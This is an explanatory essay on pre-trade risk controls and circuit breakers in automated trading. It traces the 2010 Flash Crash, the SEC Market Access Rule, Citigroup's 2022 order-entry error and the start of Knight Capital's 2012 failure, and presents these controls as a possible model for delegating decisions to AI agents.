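# Pre-trade risk controls and circuit breakers as limits on automated trading, and as a model for delegating decisions to AI

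## Automated trading and the Flash Crash of 2010

Pre-trade controls are automatic checks that can reject an order to buy or sell a security before it reaches the market. Circuit breakers are rules that stop trading for a time when a price or index moves too far. Most large financial markets have both. In the United States, both took much of their present form in the three years after the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. By 2010, programs made most of the decisions between an investor's choice to buy or sell and the trade itself. They worked faster than anyone could follow, and firms that left those decisions to people risked losing business to firms that used programs.

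Regulators mostly let trading programs decide by themselves within limits that somebody sets beforehand and enforces from outside the program, which one could call bounded delegation. Companies are now similarly drawn to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a sequence of actions by themselves towards a goal. The trading rules are one of the few long trials of delegating decisions to programs while keeping some control. Whether the lessons apply to AI agents depends on the details of how trading works.

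### The path of an order

When a pension fund sells a million shares of one company, a person usually still makes the decision to sell, but programs make nearly all the decisions that follow.

The manager can't offer the million shares all at once, because few stocks have enough liquidity, which is the amount traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. So somebody has to split the order into pieces and choose when to sell each one. Thirty years ago the manager would have telephoned a broker-dealer, a registered firm that trades securities for customers, for itself, or both, and sends orders to an exchange. A trader there would have sold the shares gradually through the day, watching how the price responded and waiting when buyers looked scarce.

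Today the broker-dealer offers an execution algorithm instead. Gensler (2010), then chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, described to a Senate committee how a client uses one. The client picks settings from a drop-down menu, such as the period over which to trade, the orders' maximum share of market volume, or how much of the order other traders can see. Once the client clicks "OK", the algorithm starts sending small orders and sets the time, price and size of each, often with no person involved.

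Each small order then passes through the broker-dealer's systems. A clerk or trader once read the ticket and could call the customer to ask whether they meant a million shares and not ten thousand. By early 2010 a program did this checking, though some broker-dealers let customers send orders under the firm's identifier with no check, a practice called naked access. Another program, the router, picks the exchange, since a US stock trades in many places at the same time.

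The exchange matches each incoming order against its order book, the list of orders still waiting to trade. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will meet that price. A market order trades at the best price available. The highest price a waiting buyer offers is the bid, the lowest a waiting seller will take is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. People used to match orders on trading floors, and at the New York Stock Exchange a dealer called a specialist had a duty to keep trading in each stock orderly. A matching engine now matches orders by a fixed rule, usually price-time priority. Orders at better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) describes this rule for the futures market where the 2010 crash began.

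The price a market order gets depends on the bids waiting in the order book. Suppose buyers are bidding for 300 shares at $20.00, 500 at $19.99 and 1,000 at $19.95. A market order to sell 1,000 shares fills the first two bids and 200 shares of the third, at an average price of about $19.99. If the second and third buyers had cancelled and the next bid below $20.00 were at $12.00, the same order would sell at an average of $14.40, with the last trade at $12.00. The price would fall this far even though nothing had changed at the company and the seller's program had followed its instructions exactly.

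A third kind of order, the stop order (or "stop-loss"), makes this worse. It stays inactive until the price falls to a chosen level, then becomes an order to sell, often a market order. Small investors use stop orders to limit their losses, but in a thin book these orders add selling when buyers are fewest.

Time priority also rewards speed. Latency is the delay between deciding on an order and its arrival at the exchange. The trader with the lowest latency can get to the front of the queue first, or cancel an order before its price is out of date. High-frequency trading developed to exploit this advantage. High-frequency traders run programs that buy and sell all day in fractions of a second, hold little at any moment, and finish the day owning close to nothing. Much of the time they act as middlemen, buying from sellers when no other buyer has arrived yet. Unlike the old specialists, many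 of them have no duty to stay in the market.

Kirilenko and colleagues had transaction records for every account that traded the main US stock index future between May 3 and May 6, 2010. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classed only 16 as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, those 16 did 34% of the trading, and nearly 190 slower middlemen did another 10%. The high-frequency traders normally made up about 34% of the buying that took the lowest waiting offer. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before that offer ran out and the price rose, and 15% in the first 100 contracts at the new price. That pattern fits a strategy of buying from slower traders just before their prices go out of date, which is very different from standing ready to buy whatever a worried seller brings.

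### The afternoon of May 6

The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, reconstructed the day in a joint report dated September 30, 2010. All times below are Eastern.

Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5%, and buy orders waiting in the market for E-mini futures had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion. An E-mini is a cash-settled futures contract on the S&P 500, worth $50 times the index, that trades only at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

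At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge, so that gains on the futures would offset losses on its stocks if share prices fell. *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, in Nautilus, names the seller as Waddell & Reed. The company used an execution algorithm set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The company had previously sold a position of this size using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

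For the first several minutes, the market absorbed the selling. Buyers included high-frequency traders and other middlemen, some investors who meant to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between linked markets. The arbitrageurs spread the selling pressure from futures to stocks, because as they bought E-minis they also sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share.

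Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders already held as many contracts as they wanted, and they sold a net total of about 2,000 while trading nearly 140,000. The price of the E-mini fell by 3%. Volume was now very high, so the execution algorithm, which set its selling rate by volume alone, sold faster.

By 2:45:13 few buyers were left who would hold the contracts, and high-frequency traders were largely passing them among themselves. The joint report calls this the "hot potato" effect. In the next 14 seconds these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

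At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Around that moment, the sale of 1,100 contracts drove the price down 12.75 index points in half a second. The price fell the last six points in five milliseconds as stop orders executed, too fast for a person to intervene.

The control that did trigger was the CME's Stop Logic. Before executing a chain of stop orders, the matching engine calculates whether the chain would move the price beyond a preset range, which for the E-mini was six points in either direction. If so, matching stops. The E-mini pause lasted five seconds, during which traders could send, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then used the same kind of auction that opens the trading day to set a single starting price from the collected orders. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price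 steadied and soon began to rise.

The selling program, which was still running, had sold about 35,000 contracts as prices fell, and it sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while the market was recovering. This is the best evidence that a lack of buyers, and not the size of the sale alone, caused the final plunge. It is weaker evidence that the pause brought the buyers back. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credits the pause with the recovery, and the timing is consistent with that, but prices had fallen so far by then that buyers might have returned anyway.

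Single stocks had no such common pause, and their worst minutes came after the futures had turned. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to shut off when prices moved too far. People at each firm then had to work out whether the price data were wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and how much more risk the firm could carry. Some firms came back with much wider spreads, and others stayed out. Each decision was prudent for the firm that made it, but together these decisions emptied the order books because trading continued without the firms. The CME's pause had stopped everyone at once, so sellers could not keep trading while buyers withdrew.

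Sell orders, many of them stop orders from small investors, then used up the other buy orders in the books and were filled at stub quotes. Market makers posted these placeholder prices, as low as a cent to buy and as high as $100,000 to sell, to meet a formal duty to quote, and never expected anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares had nearly returned to their levels before the drop. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel these trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 prices.

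### What caused it

In the official account, a badly chosen algorithm executed a large sale in a market that was already short of buyers. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* carried a statement from the seller, Waddell & Reed, denying that it had disrupted the market. The exchange, CME Group, also objected, calling the orders legitimate hedging and pointing out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and less than 9% of volume while the program ran.

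Those percentages are correct, but they are the wrong measure of the program's size, because most of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at the accounts that ended the day with a substantial position and found that, while prices were falling, the sellers among them sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought. The middlemen, fast and slow, never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so the program was enormous relative to what they could absorb.

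The circulation of contracts also bears on the 9% rule, as a little arithmetic shows. Let B be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, S the program's own sales, and k the number of extra times that each contract it sells changes hands before a lasting buyer takes it. Then

S (this minute) = 0.09 × [B + (1 + k) × S (last minute)].

If k is zero, sales settle at just under 10% of B, and the rule is as cautious as it looks. If k is 5, they settle at about 20%. Once k passes roughly 10, they grow every minute until something outside the formula stops them. The formula is only an illustration, and the real market was messier. But it shows how a limit meant to slow an activity can speed it up when the quantity the limit refers to, here volume, stops tracking the one that matters, which is liquidity.

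*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an early version of the Kirilenko study, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* six years later is more guarded. It relates second-by-second changes in traders' holdings to price changes in the same second and the previous 20, then tests whether this relation changed while prices were collapsing. The relation changed for the slower middlemen, but for the high-frequency traders it hardly differed from the three previous days.

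The finding that fast traders did not change their behavior only partly clears them of blame. The data cover only completed trades, so they cannot show whether fast traders cancelled buy orders that would otherwise have stayed in the order book. Unchanged behavior can also cause harm. Selling 2,000 contracts to get back to a comfortable position is routine on a calm morning but does real damage when there are hardly any buyers.

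Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared the price falls in five crashes with what their model predicts from the quantities sold. The 2010 fall was larger than predicted, which suggests that the speed of the selling made it worse. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, find signs that arbitrage between the futures and stock markets broke down, which would have left the seller dependent on buyers in only one market. Both findings are consistent with the official account and make it more specific, but neither is conclusive. Yueshen, writing for INSEAD Knowledge, concedes that the true cause is still not understood.

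Nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. A program placed four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini book, three or four price steps above the lowest offer, close enough for others to see but too far away to trade. When the price moved, the program moved the orders with it. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on May 6, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders totaled between $170 million and just over $200 million, or 20% to 29% of the sell side of the book. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book that day, and pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case. He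 was sentenced to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

The evidence supports little more than that Sarao's fake orders contributed to the crash. His program had run for hours, and on many other days, without a crash. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, about five minutes before the low, so they were not in the order book during the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, judge it "highly unlikely" that the orders caused the event and find the data consistent with the official account. The fake orders may well have helped scare off buyers earlier in the afternoon, but a large, fast sale into a thin market remains the better explanation.

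Sarao was the only person prosecuted for fraud in connection with the crash. The execution algorithm sold at the rate its user had chosen, the high-frequency programs traded much as they had on Monday of that week, and the triggers that shut down firms' systems worked as intended. A regulator who had tested each program separately beforehand might have approved them all, which is a large part of the case for external limits that apply to all programs.

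### The rules that followed

The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, before the May 6 crash, and adopted it that November. The rule requires broker-dealers to check orders before they reach an exchange. It was prompted by concern about naked access, in which customers' orders reached an exchange without those checks. The pauses and price bands for single stocks, however, were a direct response to the crash.

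- January 2010: the SEC proposes the Market Access Rule.
- May 6, 2010: the Flash Crash.
- June 10, 2010: the SEC approves a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moves 10% within five minutes, according to the joint report.
- July 21, 2010: the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, becomes law. It bans spoofing in futures markets from July 2011.
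- September 10, 2010: the SEC extends the trading pause to the stocks in the Russell 1000 index and to some exchange-traded funds.
- November 3, 2010: the SEC adopts the Market Access Rule.
- November 8, 2010: the SEC approves a ban on stub quotes.
- May 31, 2012: the SEC approves price bands for single stocks and tighter thresholds for the market-wide circuit breaker.
- April 8, 2013: the new thresholds take effect, and the price bands begin to apply, starting with the most heavily traded stocks.

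## Checks on every order before it reaches the market

The Market Access Rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) places the first limit on a trading program inside the broker-dealer that sends its orders. The rule applies to each order just before it leaves the firm, when blocking it means, at worst, a missed trade. Price bands and market-wide halts, by contrast, respond to what a market is already doing.

When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2010) gave an example of the danger. Some algorithms place more than 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned at that rate for two minutes before anyone noticed, sending orders that averaged 300 shares at $20 a share, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order would be worth only about $6,000, so a check on individual orders would not catch the problem, and a system would also need to track the running total.

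Smaller accidents had already happened. On September 30, 2008, a flood of mistaken orders from one firm drove Google's share price down by as much as 93%. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss because another broker that traded through it had far exceeded its credit limits. The SEC wrote the rule to prevent both harm to the market, as in the first case, and harm to the broker-dealer, as in the second.

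Firms had to comply with the rule by July 14, 2011. It covers every order that a broker-dealer sends to a stock exchange or similar venue, for a customer or for itself, and the SEC counted about 1,375 firms that would be subject to it. Some commenters wanted the SEC to deal only with naked access, but it refused because a malfunctioning program is just as dangerous when the broker-dealer owns it.

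The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", but it sets no numerical thresholds and lets each firm pick its own. This makes sense because a broker for small investors and a broker for high-frequency traders need very different limits. But a firm can have every required control and still get almost no protection if it sets the thresholds too high.

### Credit and capital limits

A broker-dealer has to set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. The SEC expects the firm to look into a customer's business, finances and trading habits before setting the customer's threshold, to document the decision, and to adjust the threshold when circumstances change. Where appropriate, the firm should also set narrower limits, such as one for a single stock or industry.

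Orders count toward a customer's limit from the moment the customer enters them. One commenter wanted to count only completed trades and block further orders once the customer had gone over the limit, but the SEC rejected this because a fast program could go far past the limit before its trades were counted. Some traders cancel most of their orders before they execute, so counting every open order in full would greatly overstate what these traders might owe. The SEC therefore lets a firm discount open orders based on their chance of execution, provided it has a reasonable model of that chance.

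Written as a formula, the system accepts a new order only if

F + (p₁ × O₁ + p₂ × O₂ + …) + N ≤ L

Here F is the value of the positions the customer has already filled, each O is the value of an open order, each p is that order's estimated chance of execution, N is the value of the new order, and L is the limit.

For example, a customer with a limit of $1,000,000 might have filled positions of $600,000 and open orders of $400,000, then send a new order for $150,000. If open orders count in full, the total is $1,150,000 and the system rejects the new order. If they count at half, the total is $600,000 + $200,000 + $150,000 = $950,000 and the system accepts it. Any weight up to 62.5% would let the order through, so the limit's reliability depends on the model used to set the weight.

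That model is most likely to fail when the firm most needs the limit. If all the open orders in the example trade, the customer ends up $150,000 over the limit. This may be very unlikely on an ordinary day, because some orders fill while the customer cancels others. But orders to buy below the current price tend to fill together when the price drops sharply. On an afternoon like May 6, 2010, bids that a model counted at half their value could all trade within seconds, and the customer would own shares that were still losing value. The SEC tells firms to keep checking their models' accuracy, but a model that was accurate on hundreds of calm days can still be badly wrong when prices drop sharply.

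Customers often trade on several exchanges at once. The SEC describes a way to limit their total orders without adding them up during the day. With a limit of $1,000,000 and five exchanges, the broker-dealer can apply a limit of $200,000 at each. The customer then can't exceed $1,000,000 in total, even though the check at each exchange ignores the other four. The broker-dealer may not move the unused part of one exchange's limit to another, so a $250,000 order would be rejected even if the customer had no other orders anywhere. This is wasteful but errs on the side of caution, whereas applying the full $1,000,000 at each exchange would allow $5,000,000 in total.

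Credit limits protect the broker-dealer from a customer who can't pay, but they do much less to protect the market. In the Flash Crash, the large E-mini sale was a genuine hedge and went out in small orders. The Market Access Rule doesn't cover futures on a broad index like the S&P 500, but even if it had applied, those orders might well have passed every check it requires.

### Implausible and repeated orders

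The rule also requires a firm's systems to catch mistakes by rejecting orders that look like duplicates and orders whose price or size is outside appropriate limits, checked order by order or over a short period.

The SEC's example of a manual error is entering an order to buy 2,000 shares at $2 as 2 shares at $2,000. Both are worth $4,000, so a credit limit would block both or neither, but a check that compares the order's price with the current quote catches the error. Firms therefore use several checks together. Common ones cap an order's dollar value, its number of shares, its distance from the market price, and its size relative to the stock's average daily trading volume. The volume cap matters because an order for 50,000 shares is routine in a very large company but could be several days' trading in a small one.

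Firms build these checks as either hard or soft blocks. A hard block rejects the order and the trader can't override it, while a soft block shows a warning and lets the trader decide whether to go ahead. Soft blocks exist because unusual orders are often intentional, but they catch mistakes only if the trader pays attention to the warning.

People can also get around a limit on single orders by splitting the order. Staff at Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London broker-dealer, did this in May 2018, according to a *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. A client was moving about 3.5 million shares of one company to Citigroup from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number of shares at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded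 its €20 million cap. Staff saw that the buy order had failed, split it into two orders below the cap, and resubmitted them.

The first, for 2 million shares with no limit on price, reached the closing auction in time. The second did not, and staff noticed only after the auction that the sell order had failed too. The lone buy order pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's cap had worked as designed, but trading desks and execution algorithms routinely split large orders, so a cap on each order does little to limit the total. This is why the rule also refers to checks "over a short period of time".

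Duplicate orders are harder to define. An execution algorithm may properly send hundreds of nearly identical small orders, and commenters warned that a crude check would reject orders that customers wanted. The SEC responded that firms should consider the type of customer and its past trading when they set the check.

In May 2021 Citigroup's London firm had a real accident much like the SEC's example. While working a client's order in one stock, its systems began sending about 600 orders a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27. By the time Citigroup's staff stopped the program at 14:45, it had generated 1,066,493 orders, almost nine times as many as in the SEC's example.

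Citigroup had a check for duplicates, but it was off. In January the business had asked technology staff to disable some checks in the router, because another system already ran the same checks earlier in the order's path. A software bug then also switched off the duplicate check and the checks on volume and price. The staff who monitored the algorithm didn't notice, because they relied on alerts from the check. A disabled check sends no alerts, so their screens looked the same as they would have if there were no errors. The only sure way to tell whether a check is working is to send a bad order in a test and see whether the system blocks it.

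Other checks enforce rules that already existed. For example, the system must refuse an order for a stock if an exchange has halted trading in it, or for a security that the customer may not trade. Only people the firm has approved may use the trading systems, and the firm's surveillance staff must receive a report of each trade immediately. The SEC did not require the staff to look for fraud or manipulation that quickly, since these usually take longer to recognize.

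### Who controls the checks

The broker-dealer must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. Before the rule, some broker-dealers relied on a customer's assurance that it had proper controls. The SEC ended this practice because it, in effect, let customers police themselves.

A broker-dealer can't rely on risk software that the customer or the customer's affiliates designed, built or maintain. Some commenters objected that customers' technology could be just as effective as anyone else's, and one warned that delays from independent systems "could destroy the business model" of certain firms. The SEC accepted that some customers had good systems but kept the ban. A customer may add tighter limits of its own but can't loosen the broker-dealer's.

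The broker-dealer can buy the software from an independent company or an exchange, and the software can even run on the supplier's premises. But only the broker-dealer may decide to change the settings, and it has to investigate whether the product works rather than rely on the supplier's word, even if the supplier is an exchange.

The SEC's one exception lets a broker-dealer assign some of the regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and knows the final customer better. The original broker-dealer can't assign the credit limits or the checks for mistaken orders, and it remains responsible for any checks it assigns.

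Several commenters wanted the exchanges to run some of the checks, so that every order on an exchange would face the same ones. The SEC welcomed additional checks by exchanges but left the main duty with the broker-dealer, which is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier and bears the immediate financial risk. This arrangement is sound for customers' orders, because a customer gains from speed and high limits, while the broker-dealer may have to pay if the customer can't.

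The separation is weaker when a firm trades for itself, because the people who want the limit raised work for the same employer as the people who guard it. At Citigroup's London firm, traders in equity derivatives made about 985 changes to a size limit in an automated quoting system between January 2020 and February 2021, 31 of which raised it. The firm's policy required a risk committee to approve every change, but the traders never obtained approval and, the PRA found, did not know they needed it.

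To keep the controls effective, the last part of the rule requires the firm to review them at least once a year, following written procedures and keeping a record. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Several commenters wanted a risk or compliance officer to sign instead, and one pointed out that a chief executive is unlikely to be an expert in computerized controls. The SEC agreed that specialists would do most of the work, but it wanted the most senior person at the firm to be accountable. It budgeted five hours of the chief executive's time a year, at an estimated $20,275, which was about two-thirds of its original estimate for the legal and compliance side of the yearly review.

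Having to sign can make a chief executive ask hard questions beforehand. But the signature is weak evidence that any particular check works, because five hours is not enough to test one.

### What the checks cost

The SEC and the industry gave widely different estimates of the cost. The SEC's figures are averages per firm, and the higher ones come from individual comment letters.

| Cost | SEC's estimate per firm | Commenters' estimates |
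|---|---|---|
| Technology, at the start | $51,000 | About $750,000 to build a system in-house |
| Technology, each year | $47,300 | From $500,000 to more than $2 million |
| Legal and compliance, at the start | $32,200 | 10 to 20 times the SEC's projection for compliance |
| Legal and compliance, each year | $34,800 | $500,000 to $1 million for a consultant to review the controls |

For all 1,375 firms together, the SEC expected costs of about $114 million at the start and $113 million a year after that.

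Part of the gap comes from averaging. The SEC assumed that most firms already had nearly everything the rule required. In its illustration, 5% of firms had to build a system from scratch, each spending about $168,000 on staff and $102,500 on equipment, or roughly $270,000 in total. That is far above the $51,000 average but still little more than half the lowest estimate from a commenter.

Neither the SEC nor the commenters had measured what the checks would cost. The SEC relied largely on conversations with people in the industry, and commenters who would have to pay had a reason to name high figures. The cost for a large firm with fast customers was probably closer to the commenters' figures, and the SEC conceded that some firms would pay that much. It also accepted that the checks would slow orders and could burden small broker-dealers more than large ones.

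### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, such checks only partly worked at Citigroup's London firm. British rules applied there instead of Rule 15c3-5, and they also require firms to prevent mistaken orders. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, and the PRA both published detailed findings two years later.

A client had asked the firm to sell futures on a world stock index. On a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to hedge part of the resulting position by selling $58 million of European shares. The tool traders often used to work out such a basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600,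 so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the value, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's previous closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

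At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and chose to override them without reading the whole list. A second box then showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm.

The FCA traced the basket through the firm's systems:

| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
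|---|---|---|
| Basket that the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

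The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, but their limits were loose. They applied to each stock separately and rejected any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, which was well under the dollar limit but more than twenty times what the trader had meant to sell in all the stocks together.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but nobody had extended it to the London desk. London did have a hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed the firm's execution algorithms. The FCA found that either block would have stopped the entire basket if it had applied.

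The basket triggered a soft block on baskets above $100 million. But this warning also depended on the missing market data, so it displayed only a message that the system could not find the value. The value field and the basket warning looked like independent safeguards, but both failed because neither had a price for the index.

The PRA's findings about earlier years also help explain the trader's behavior. In November 2020 another trader on the same desk had closed a similar warning box without spotting a problem with the order, and explained that traders saw such warnings often. Three months before that, internal auditors had reported that managers in a related part of the equities business were not monitoring traders' overrides of soft blocks. People who dismiss harmless warnings every day will eventually dismiss a serious one. A better layout would have helped, but perhaps not enough,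 because the last box was short and showed the $196 billion plainly.

Once the algorithm began to sell, four more checks suspended a total of 242 orders. One was supposed to suspend an order if the stock's price moved too far after the order arrived, but it suspended only eight. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

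The algorithm's slow pace probably did the most to limit the damage. The trader had chosen a program that spreads an order over the day in line with each stock's usual trading pattern. In about 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Because its schedule was based on past volume, it did not speed up in response to heavy trading that morning, unlike the program that sold E-minis in the Flash Crash.

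The people assigned to watch the orders did little to help. The team responsible was on leave and had handed over to a desk that normally looked after outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none of them. When European markets fell, its staff phoned around the firm and read the newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out most of the alerts. The team emailed about the problem at 9:31 and, having heard nothing, followed up four hours later.

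By then the trader had long since found the mistake. At 9:07 the trader checked the desk's risk in another system, expecting a position of just over $1 billion in the client's trade, and saw that the desk was short $800 million and selling more. It took several attempts to cancel the basket, which stopped at 9:10:30.

An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The sudden selling of $1.4 billion of shares on a holiday morning is the obvious explanation, though the FCA wrote only that the fall coincided with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA (2024) fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it another £33.9 million, both after discounts for settling. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading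 rules.

The PRA fined Citigroup for longer-running failings as well as for what happened that morning. The regulator had told the firm repeatedly since 2018 that its controls were weak, and Citigroup's own auditors had said much the same. The firm had been slow to fix the problems. An outside reviewer later found that it had tested its systems one at a time and had never followed an order through all of them. An end-to-end test might have exposed the gap between the London order system and the algorithm.

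Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup cut the limit for each stock order from $2 billion to $250 million, returned the price check to 5%, and applied the 95% volume limit to orders that went through its algorithms. It also added a hard block in London for baskets above $4 billion. That block would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but its threshold is almost seventy times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. If the trader had added one zero and entered $580 million, the block would have let the order through, and the firm would again have depended on its other checks and on somebody reading the warnings. A hard block has to sit above the largest order that a desk might really want to send, so it can't catch mistakes smaller than that.

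### What examiners still find

Fifteen years after US firms first had to comply with Rule 15c3-5, FINRA's examiners still find many of the same faults at broker-dealers. *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, lists firms that have set no reasonable limits, have set limits that are too loose for their business, or can't show how they arrived at them.

Temporary changes to controls are a common weak point. Firms raise a customer's limit during the day without proper approval, or fail to make sure it goes back down afterwards. Citigroup's price check had the same problem for two years. Traders have an immediate need for a higher limit, but nobody is waiting for it to come down again, so it makes sense for the system to restore the old limit automatically.

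Examiners also find orders that bypass the checks entirely. Some firms exclude certain types of order from their price controls, such as orders with a price limit for the close of trading. Some run separate control systems and never add up what one customer is sending through all of them. The SEC's division of a limit across five exchanges is safe only because the five parts add up to the whole, and separate systems don't guarantee this unless someone designs them to.

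Other firms let an exchange choose their financial thresholds, which defeats the requirement of direct and exclusive control. Some can't list the systems and limits they examined in their yearly review, so it is unclear what evidence supports the chief executive's certificate.

FINRA also describes what better firms do. Staff follow written steps and record their reasons before releasing an order that has triggered a soft block, and a supervisor later checks whether the reasons were good. When one source of prices fails, the system uses another, such as the last trade or the previous day's close. Such a fallback could have given Citigroup's order system a believable index price instead of minus 1. These firms also test whether their hard blocks trigger, which might have revealed the disabled duplicate check in 2021.

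One of these practices partly protects the market as well as the broker-dealer. When a firm splits a large order, it can compare the price of each later piece with the market price when the first piece went out. If the price has moved a long way, the firm's own selling may be the cause. This check could catch a large sale that does damage in total even though each order is harmless by itself, much like the sale that set off the Flash Crash. FINRA presents the check as good practice, but the rule doesn't specifically require it.

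Pre-trade controls can fail in ordinary ways. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the exchange fined the firm over weak controls there and at its predecessor, Cowen, between November 2021 and April 2026. The firm's limit based on average daily volume was too high to be of much use alongside its other size limits.

FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* appears to concern the same case and gives more detail. For shares priced above $50, Cowen's price check allowed orders up to 5% away from the market, while the exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3%. An order 4% away could therefore pass the check and produce a trade that the exchange would regard as an obvious mistake. Cowen also failed to apply the check to orders that clients had amended electronically,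 so a client could send an order at a sensible price and then change it to a bad one. The firm also had no system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. That gap seems to have lasted until July 2025, more than three years after Citigroup's trader clicked through 711 warnings.

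## Knight Capital and the kill switch

In 2012, Knight Capital was one of the largest US broker-dealers and accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1, just over a year after the Market Access Rule began to apply, a program at the firm sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The firm had badly failed to comply with the rule. The fullest account of that morning is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case.

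Checks on individual orders are meant to prevent faults like this. If they fail, a kill switch can immediately stop a program from sending new orders and cancel those still open. Knight had no procedure for halting the faulty program, and its losses led exchanges and regulators to consider kill switches.

### Old code on the eighth server

The program was a router called SMARS. It split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges and other venues. Years earlier, Knight had used a router feature named Power Peg. As Power Peg sent out child orders, a separate function counted the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the parent order was complete.

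Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. The move disabled the count Power Peg needed in order to stop, so the code would keep sending orders if anything activated it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which would start on August 1. Knight intended its new code to replace Power Peg, and the code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated the old feature. From July 27, technicians copied the new code onto the router's servers in stages, but one technician missed the last of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed.

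Missing one server led to disaster because Knight had reused a flag. With a new flag, the old code on the eighth server probably could not have recognized the new orders, and Power Peg would have stayed dormant.

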